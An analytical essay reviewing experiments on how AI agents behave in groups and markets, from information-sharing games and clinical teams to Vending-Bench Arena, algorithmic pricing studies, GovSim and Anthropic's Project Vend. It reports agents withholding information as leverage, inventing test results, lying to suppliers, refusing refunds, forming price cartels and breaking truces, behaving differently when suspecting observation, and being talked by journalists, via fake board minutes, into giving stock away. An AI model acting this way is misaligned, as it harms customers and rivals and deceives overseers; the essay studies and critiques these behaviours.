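Sending a piece doesn't change an agent's own revenue, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent to a request. An agent that follows its instructions should always agree to it. The task therefore poses no dilemma and requires no clever strategy.

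An agent that plays well asks for what it needs in one round and submits the task in the next. Each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, so the group can finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completed 204 on average, because information becomes easier to get as copies spread. Yadav and colleagues use this as the optimum.

Eight models each played the game five times. Their results barely correlated with general capability (0.16). OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

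With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 by the standard formula, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship. Yadav and colleagues also measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Those ratings don't test how well a model runs something over time. All eight models date from 2025, so the results don't show how current models would play.

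The o3 result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a correlation. Although o3 is a capable model, it did very badly at an easy task, and its scores hardly varied between runs.

### Unwilling or unable?

A group can score badly because its members won't share, or because they can't organise their own requests and tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by having a program take over one side of the exchange at a time.

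With automatic requests, the program asks for every piece that each agent needs. The agents only decide whether to send what others want, so a low score suggests that they are unwilling to share. With automatic sending, the program truthfully answers every request. The agents decide what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score suggests that they are unable to do the task.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
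|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but is bad at organising its own work, while o3 organises its work well but doesn't share readily. o3 reaches 95% of the optimum when a program does the sending, so it can clearly play the game, but only 15% when the group relies on o3 to send.

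The agents' private notes fit this explanation. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game is for sale. The notes may be after-the-fact justifications, but they match what the agents did.

The method has a flaw, because automating the requests changed more than it should have. This is clearest with o3-mini. Automation should remove one source of failure and leave the score the same or higher, but o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. In the normal game it had answered 95% of requests, which suggests it was willing to share. Perhaps the agents coped badly with so many automatic requests, or shared more freely when they were also making requests themselves. Unwillingness is a convincing explanation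 for o3, where the notes and both automated versions agree, but a doubtful one for o3-mini.

In the version with automatic sending, a program answers every request, so an agent's results barely depend on what the other agents choose to do. This makes it close to a solo test of the same task. Failing it was a useful warning here, since the two models that did, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did badly in the normal game. The other six all scored 75% or more, but their results in the normal game ranged from 17% to 79%, so a good solo score was of little use in predicting how a model would do in the group.

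### What got the agents to share

Yadav and colleagues then tried three simple remedies. They spelled out the best policy in three short steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready). They paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared. They also hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's own earlier notes, in case comparisons were making the agents competitive.

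The bonus raised o3's output from 17% of the optimum to about 49%. This makes sense if o3 was unwilling to share, because the bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to do so. The three-step policy raised GPT-5-mini's output from 39% to about 77%.

Hiding information had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though only from 6% to 12%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been using the public information to coordinate.

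The paper concludes that clear instructions help agents that lack competence and bonuses help agents that lack willingness, but the results only partly support this. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini both looked unwilling in the automated test but gained more from the instructions than from the bonus.

If three lines of instructions can double a group's output, a tester needs to know a model's instructions and incentives, as well as the model itself, to predict how it will cooperate.

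### The best parts don't always make the best team

So far, every team has consisted of copies of one model. A developer could instead test several models and choose the best one for each role.

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 real hospital cases of abdominal pain from appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. The work had three parts: ordering tests, reading the lab results, and making a diagnosis.

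Eight models each did the whole job alone on half of the cases. GPT-4o was the most efficient at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 was the best at reading lab results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed the most cases correctly (78%). Bedi and colleagues then combined these three into a "Best of Breed" team and tested it on the other half.

The team got 67.7% of the diagnoses right. The best single agent got 75.6%, and the best of the other teams got 77.4%. That best team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to order tests and read results, and GPT-4o to make the diagnosis. Neither model had ranked first at any of the jobs it was given.

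Most of the problems began when GPT-4o stopped ordering tests too early, often before ordering the scans needed for a diagnosis. Gemini then tried to order more tests, which wasn't its job, and made up the results. This happened in 165 of 1,190 cases, compared with 5 for the best team. In a hospital, invented evidence arguably makes a wrong diagnosis worse.

Gemini's 78% came from cases in which it ordered the tests itself, presumably choosing the ones it would need later. In the team, it had to work with whatever GPT-4o had collected, so its solo score was measured under different conditions.

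The score for ordering tests partly explains the poor result. It rewarded models for covering the recommended kinds of test with as few tests as possible, and across all the systems in the study it had no correlation with correct diagnoses (−0.06). Using a better solo measure might have produced a better team. Bedi and colleagues also picked the best of 25 other teams after seeing the results, which inflates the 77.4% a little. But the Best of Breed team also lost to seven of the eight single agents, so comparing it with a lucky winner doesn't mainly explain its poor result.

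### Teams that don't listen to their expert

In a discussion, by contrast, a team could simply adopt the answer of whichever member knows best. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents do this. They put four different models in a team, let them talk for four rounds, and took a majority vote. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

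| Benchmark | Team | Best single member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main finding is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the team with the last column, which is what a team would score if it knew which member to trust on every question, something no team can know in practice.

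On every benchmark except MATH-500, the teams scored within two points of their best single member. For question-answering teams like these, the best member's solo score is therefore quite a good forecast of the team's score. The small difference on those four benchmarks is also an argument against paying for the other three members.

Pappu and colleagues found a bigger gap in exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, a team whose spacecraft has crashed on the moon ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent received NASA's ranking and reasons, but the team's errors were still 79% larger than that agent's alone. Telling the team which agent was the expert didn't help, and the gap was 82%. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

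The agents mostly compromised. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater would be little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and had heated suits. Another agent said the expert had made valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse in two of the three exercises, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams were further from their expert's score.

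These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small, old models, so newer agents may be better at recognising when someone knows more than they do.

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another version of the experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the results hardly got worse. They suspect that compromise explains both findings, since averaging everyone's views dilutes a saboteur's ranking as well as an expert's.

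## Simulated markets and shared resources

The teams in those studies shared a goal. In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs gives each agent its own vending machine at the same location and scores each agent individually, so an agent can do well at the expense of its rivals, suppliers or customers. The agents can email each other, trade goods and choose whether to cooperate.

The job is otherwise much the same as in the solo version, but pricing is a lot harder. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs, so a machine that charges a few cents more than the one beside it may sell almost nothing.

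Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes the set-up of the July 2026 round. The machines stood on a busy tourist street in San Francisco, and each agent wrote under a human name. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models. They could also report each other to a management address. TechRepublic says that every report got the same automated reply and that management never stepped in.

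### Cartels from February to June

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 played against three other agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and recruited all three into a price-fixing cartel, Claude World reports. The price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.6 also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals desperate for stock. In the solo version, it had lied to suppliers and customers but had no rivals to mislead or overcharge.

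When Opus 4.7 then played against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it cheated suppliers and customers as it had when playing alone, while GPT-5.5 dealt honestly with both and still made more money. Andon Labs concluded that GPT-5.5 had won without misconduct. It also found that GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels, but called this only "semi-concerning". The win is therefore good evidence against the idea that an agent has to deceive people to win, but weaker evidence against the idea that winners collude.

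Opus 4.8 lost to both of them in May. It priced Coke well above its competitors, did not lower the price when sales stopped, and called this "premium positioning" in its reasoning. It was better at colluding than competing. In one run it agreed to a pact, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that the pact had held perfectly. Andon Labs also found that it divided the market with rivals and often threatened a price war against any that undercut the agreed price.

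In June, Claude Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Across the five runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its offers, but GPT-5.5, which had taken part in cartels in an earlier round, never did.

Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a pact. Emails about coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of its messages, so volume can't be the whole explanation. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

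In one run, Fable 5 recognized price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and ruled it out, but later considered proposing it anyway under the name "market stabilization". If a tester had asked it in a single-agent test whether price-fixing was acceptable, it would probably have given a good answer.

### A price floor that nobody kept

The July round put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed the first pact, under which nobody would sell them for less than $2.15. As soon as its rivals agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

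Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also cut its price to $2.14. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it, Inc. Russia reports.

Some made-up sales figures show why a pact like this is so fragile. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. If everyone charges $2.15, each machine sells 10 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $6.50. If one machine drops its price to $2.14 and gets every customer, it earns $19.20 that day. If the others match it the next day, each machine earns $6.40 a day from then on. The machine that cut its price first gained $12.70 and now loses 10 cents a day, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained.

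The two sellers in the theory section had much better reasons to keep their agreement than sellers in the Arena do, because not all of their customers switched to the cheaper drink and two days of competition wiped out the gain from cheating. In the Arena, a pact can hold only if the others respond to a one-cent cut with something much harsher than a one-cent cut of their own, so Opus 4.8's threats of a price war make sense.

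Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the round, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't measure untrustworthiness very well, since an agent that makes more deals has more to break. But TechFeed reports that in one particularly bad betrayal, Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3.

Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to. It offered its competitors bulk discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June, when it saw a chance to make a competitor depend on it for stock.

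TechFeed reports final Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5, which broke the most promises, thus finished narrowly behind Sol. Andon Labs' leaderboard for the solo test confirms that Opus 5's record $11,182 is a solo average, so presenting it as a result against competitors misreports that loss as a record win.

Refusing refunds added little to Opus 5's final balance. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54 (about $1.40 per run), while Sol paid $655 (about $109 per run). If Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, its final balance would have been about 1.5% lower.

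### A round without collusion

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models played four Arena games in September without colluding. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Nobody could have inferred this from how the two models treat suppliers and customers. Opus 5.5 still refuses refunds, and it lies in solo runs. In one of them, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. An honest record with suppliers wouldn't have been a reliable sign either, because GPT-5.5 had one and still joined cartels in the spring.

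GPT-6 Sol's results got better, but its conduct got worse. It won three of the four games, but it is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If both models were equally likely to collude in a game, this split would occur less than 1% of the time. But they also faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a pact itself, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded with anyone. Andon Labs could test how much of the improvement is due to Opus 5.5 itself by putting it in a game with Opus 5.

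### Do the solo rankings hold up?

Seven pairs of models have both solo balances and a known ranking in the Arena. The solo figures come from Andon Labs' leaderboard or its September post, except the one for Opus 4.8, which is the max-effort balance from Anthropic's system card.

| Pair | Ahead alone | Ahead in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, by $7,945 | Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, by $5,193 | GPT-6 Sol, by $2,436 |
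| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, by $4,532 | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol, by $3,891 | GPT-6 Sol, by $2,600 |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7, by $3,413 | GPT-5.5 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5, by $1,563 | GPT-5.6 Sol, by about $400 |
| Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7, by $1,302 | Opus 5.5, by $164 |

The solo order held in the Arena for the four pairs with the largest solo gaps and reversed for the three with the smallest. This is roughly what to expect if solo skill helps there but other things matter too. It also matches the pattern among Hu and colleagues' 41 models, where solo scores could separate very different models but not similar ones.

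The table's neat split is weak evidence of a pattern, because the seven pairs come from a handful of line-ups and are not independent experiments. The last two reversals could easily be due to chance, since the leaderboard lists a margin of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5's solo average alone.

Opus 4.7's large solo lead over GPT-5.5 makes their reversal in the Arena more interesting, but that lead depends on Opus 4.7's effort setting. At high effort, Opus 4.7 earned $7,971 alone, only about $450 more than GPT-5.5. If it played the Arena at that setting, the reversal overturned only this small lead.

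Solo balances are worse at predicting how much an agent will earn in the Arena. Compared with running alone, GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less there, Grok 4.7 earned 25% less, Opus 5.5 earned 12% less, and Opus 5 earned about 37% less. It is hard to say how much of each drop comes from competition, because the Arena can't simply be splitting one solo machine's customers three ways. The September agents together earned about $26,600, far more than any model has earned alone.

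### What a handful of games can show

The obvious objection to these results is the small number of runs. The rounds for which Andon Labs gives a number had four to six games each. That is enough to show that a model sometimes fixes prices, but not nearly enough to estimate how often. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged in July that their test offers individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy different models are.

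Another problem is that Andon Labs designs the test, runs it and decides what counts as misconduct. Epoch AI also publishes solo results, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. The press coverage also depends on the company's posts.

This is a bigger problem for conduct than for money. The simulation calculates the bank balance, but someone has to decide whether a wrong price in an email is a lie or a mistake. For the September round, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. That rule is sensible but probably misses some lies. The spring verdict on GPT-5.5 also depended on such a judgment, since a stricter reader would have counted its cartels as misconduct.

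Anthropic's audit gave Opus 5 a misalignment score of 2.3, better than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, according to TechFeed's summary. A buyer who relied on that score would have expected Opus 5 to behave better than Fable 5, and probably would not have expected a cartel in every game.

### "It's only a simulation"

The objection that the agents knew they were in a simulation applies to this test as well as the solo one. Opus 4.8 reasoned that messages about prices were allowed "in this sim", and Andon Labs attributes many of Fable 5's excuses to its growing awareness that it was in a simulation.

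Petersson, of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. According to Inc. Russia, he concludes that the artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results. This seems right, within limits, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might be wrong, and an agent that runs a real shop through emails and a bank account sees much the same text as one that runs a simulated shop.

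But the reply doesn't show how the models would behave if they believed their customers were real. They might even behave worse if some of their restraint came from suspecting that a tester was watching, as Opus 4.8's worries about penalties suggest.

Awareness of the simulation also can't easily explain why the models differ. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 in none, although the test works the same way for both. For awareness to explain this, Opus 5.5 would have to be much worse at recognizing the simulation, which seems unlikely for the newer model.

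If a model's awareness that it is in a simulation makes the Arena results worthless as evidence about real shops, the solo results are worthless too, because a model that can recognise a simulated street with three vending machines can presumably recognise one with a single machine.

These objections all concern how far the results apply outside the simulation. Within it, the score clearly rewarded much of the harm. Refusing refunds, inventing quotes and forming a cartel all raise an agent's balance, and the score doesn't count customers' losses. The score didn't force agents to cheat, though, and the amount Sol spent on refunds shows that honesty sometimes cost little.

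### Pricing programs that can't talk

The Arena's agents agree on prices by email, so a tester can read the agreement. Economists had already shown that much simpler programs can reach high prices without exchanging messages.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning programs, which have no concept of a cartel, in a simulated market. Each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It tries random prices at first, updates the table after each sale period, and experiments less over time.

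In their main market, each product costs 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Two sellers reached an average of 0.85. Their demand formula gives each seller a profit of about 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly, so a gain of 0.85 means that each earned about 0.32, or over 40% more than by competing. The gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

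High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might just have failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both prices rose back to their earlier levels. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to high prices, which is what a cartel needs to survive.

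A tester can copy this check, because it only requires taking over one agent for one move. The check can also show whether two sellers charge a high price because they are bad at pricing, since such sellers would have no reason to retaliate. A record of a stable market could not show this.

The experiment's weakness is that the programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 periods on average for their behavior to stabilize. For a shop that changed its prices once a day, that would take more than 2,300 years.

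### Language models learn faster

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) removed most of that delay in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They used the same kind of market but let language models set the prices. In each period, an agent was given the recent history of prices and profits and the plans it had written earlier, then updated those plans and chose a new price. The agents could not message each other.

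The study first tested each model alone, as a monopolist setting prices. GPT-4 reliably found a price close to the best one, which several other models of the time couldn't do, so the researchers used GPT-4 for the main experiment.

When two GPT-4 agents shared the market, they settled within 300 periods on prices well above the competitive level, which is bad for customers. GPT-4 had passed the solo test by finding a profitable price as a monopolist. That test couldn't have revealed that it would also keep prices high alongside a competitor, because the monopoly price is the correct answer when there is only one seller.

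Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. The two main prompts both asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but one also reminded the agent that undercutting its competitor would usually increase sales. Agents given this reminder set lower prices, although still above the competitive level. Without it, agents earned close to what a cartel would. In their written plans, the agents worried about starting a price war, which suggests one cause of the high prices. An agent that never undercuts its rival for fear of retaliation helps keep prices high, even if nobody planned it.

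As in the Arena, the agents scored better by doing harm. They had instructions to maximise profit, and profit was higher when both charged too much. Fish and colleagues could detect the harm only because they already knew the competitive price and could compare the agents' prices with it. A tester in a real market would not be given the competitive price.

The main results come from pairs of identical agents running a model that is now very old, and identical agents may settle on a common price more easily. The Arena hints that mixed groups are less stable, since its three different models kept breaking their agreements in July. But their customers would all leave over a one-cent price difference, while the identical agents had more loyal customers.

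### Training for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train competing agents to persuade people better than their rivals. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the audience, taking on the roles of different people. It read competing messages and chose between them, and the researchers used those choices to train the two models.

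The trained models won more often, and they also became less honest. These are the paper's headline results:

| Task | Gain in success | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

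The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. In the sales task, a typical failure would be a pitch claiming that a product is made of a material that isn't in its description.

The 188.6% figure is a relative increase, so how serious it is depends on the starting rate. Disinformation nearly tripled, which could mean a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%.

El and Zou's metric rewarded messages that won over the audience, whether or not they were true, and lying evidently helped often enough for the models to learn it in training. The simulated customers also never received the product. A real shop that advertised leather and delivered plastic would face returns and bad reviews, so a test with repeat customers might produce less deception.

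It is also unclear how much this effect depends on competition. The audience compares rival messages, but the rival doesn't adapt or retaliate within the contest. A lone writer trained to please the same gullible audience might well have picked up the same habits. If so, the experiment shows more about the effect of a bad reward than about the effect of other agents. Comparing these writers with ones trained on a separate score for each message would help distinguish the two effects.

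### Fishing from the same lake

In all of these experiments, the agents harm people outside their group, but agents that share a resource harm each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The fish left in the lake double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

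The best plan is easy to work out. If the agents catch 50 tons between them each month, the remaining 50 double and refill the lake, so each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and no one can catch any more.

Suppose one agent takes 11 tons in the first month instead of 10. The lake recovers to 98 tons instead of 100, and if everyone then sticks to a sustainable share, each catches 9.8 tons a month. Over the remaining 11 months, the greedy agent loses 2.2 tons in exchange for the one extra ton it took, and the other four lose 8.8 tons between them. Even a selfish agent should therefore leave the extra ton in the lake, provided it can think a year ahead and trusts the others to do the same.

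An agent with the lake to itself would bear the full loss of 11 tons, so overfishing would lower its score sharply. In the group, four-fifths of the loss falls on others. A solo fishing test would show whether an agent can plan, but not whether it holds back when others bear most of the loss.

Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best one kept it going for the full year in fewer than 54% of its runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did what they were about to do.

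Some of the failure came from poor reasoning, which a solo test can detect. Piatti and colleagues also asked the models written questions about the simulation, such as how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock. Models that answered well tended to sustain the resource for longer. This is some of the better evidence that a solo score can predict behaviour in a group. The link is plausible because an agent that can't calculate the sustainable amount can't deliberately stay within it.

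Unlike the other experiments, GovSim records not only each agent's catch but also how long the shared resource survived, how much the whole group caught, and how equally the agents shared it. Overfishing can increase an agent's own catch in the short run, but it counts as a failure on the group measures even when one agent benefited.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments in a reproducibility study and got more hopeful results. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt about everybody acting the same way, while smaller models failed without it. In groups that mixed strong and weak models, the strong ones could get the weak ones to fish sustainably. A weak model's failure in a group of its own copies was therefore not enough to predict how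 it would behave alongside stronger models.

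## Observing agents in real deployments

The agents in those simulations had made-up customers and couldn't lose anyone's money. Observing agents with real customers avoids the objection that they misbehave only because they detect that nobody will get hurt. A single case proves that something can happen outside a simulation, but it can't show how often, and it usually can't show why unless there is something to compare it with.

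### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs turned the vending simulation into a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and talked to real customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

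Claudius lost money. An earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had turned $500 into an average of $2,218 in the first Vending-Bench, so a buyer who went by the average would have expected a profit. One loss doesn't contradict that score, since the same model had failed to make money in two of its five simulated runs. The reasons for the loss are more informative:

| What went wrong in the shop | Could the first Vending-Bench have shown it? |
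|---|---|
| Customers talked the agent into discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube | No, customers couldn't talk to it |
| It didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online | No, customers couldn't make offers |
| It quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them at a loss | Yes, it could set a price below cost |
| It raised a price because of high demand only once | Yes, sales depended on price |
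| It claimed to be a person | Yes, agents had similar breakdowns |

In the simulation, a formula decided how many drinks people bought. Nobody could ask the agent for anything, so an agent that gives in to polite requests would score as well as one that doesn't. Tests for collusion have the same problem when they include no other agents.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

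The simulation was a better guide to the shop's strangest episode. On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. In the simulation, a shopkeeper had similarly reported its daily fee to the FBI.

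Later models had the opposite fault in the simulation, where Opus 4.7 paid no refunds. Fixing one of these faults may make the other worse, since Anthropic attributed Opus 4.7's dishonesty partly to its business training.

### A manager with the same blind spots

The business did better in its second phase, according to a December report from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, and check prices with a web browser. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business added machines in New York and London.

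Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $4 item costs the shop as much as four 25% discounts on the same item, so fewer discounts didn't necessarily mean more profit. Seymour Cash, the manager, turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

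Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager. A second agent can catch the first one's mistakes unless it makes the same ones. For example, when an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents responded enthusiastically. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

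Other changes seem to have helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. It also added an agent called Clothius to design and sell custom T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks adding Clothius worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. That fits Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, where teams helped most when the work was easy to divide.

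These results cannot show how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several of them at overlapping times. The customers' policies, π₋ᵢ in the earlier notation, also changed along with the agent's. Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the agent would probably have lost less money even without changes to it.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic lent the agent to the Wall Street Journal in mid-November 2025 to find customers who weren't bored yet. The newspaper's Joanna Stern describes the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima.

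The journalists began with the older set-up, in which Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop alone under the name Claudius. While only a handful of people could message it, Claudius stuck to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

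After a week, the journalists got the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and a manager, Seymour Cash. For a while it refused to lower prices. Then one of the journalists produced fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything was free again. The journalists now had to convince the manager too, but it relied on Claudius for its information and was no better at spotting a forgery.

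In the same month, Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in the newly released Vending-Bench 2. That is a different model, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the customers. But the dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds that Andon Labs had added to the simulation were still very different from dozens of people who could compare notes and try something new each day. Anthropic says that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

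In the newsroom trial, determined people talked both versions of the agent into giving away its stock. The trial doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent and they had fun breaking it. Anthropic also says the model had fewer guardrails than the public version.

The reason for the collapse isn't clear either. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. But more customers meant both more messages and more attempts at persuasion, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Andon Labs' Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agent is "really good" with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once.

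A shopkeeper that does one thing at a time for customers who can't speak has a much easier job.

### Better agents, smaller donations

Changes in the people around the agents can also hide an improvement in the agents themselves. In AI Village, agents built on models from several companies work together on open-ended goals while the public watches. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that newer agents raised $510 when they repeated the fundraiser in 2026.

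The 2026 agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, and Tekofsky considers them far more capable than the 2025 agents. But the project no longer let people join the agents' chat, where the audience had encouraged and helped the 2025 agents. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then, and the 2026 agents addressed most of their promotion to other AIs, which presumably had no money to give.

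Tekofsky says that a field experiment like this can't neatly isolate causes, and rightly doesn't conclude that better models are worse at raising money. Testing whether the models had improved at fundraising would have required running the old agents again in 2026, with the same audience.

### German fuel stations

Economists have had more success with comparisons in the German retail fuel market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software that became widely available to fuel stations there in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe the software as AI-driven, but it wasn't a language model.

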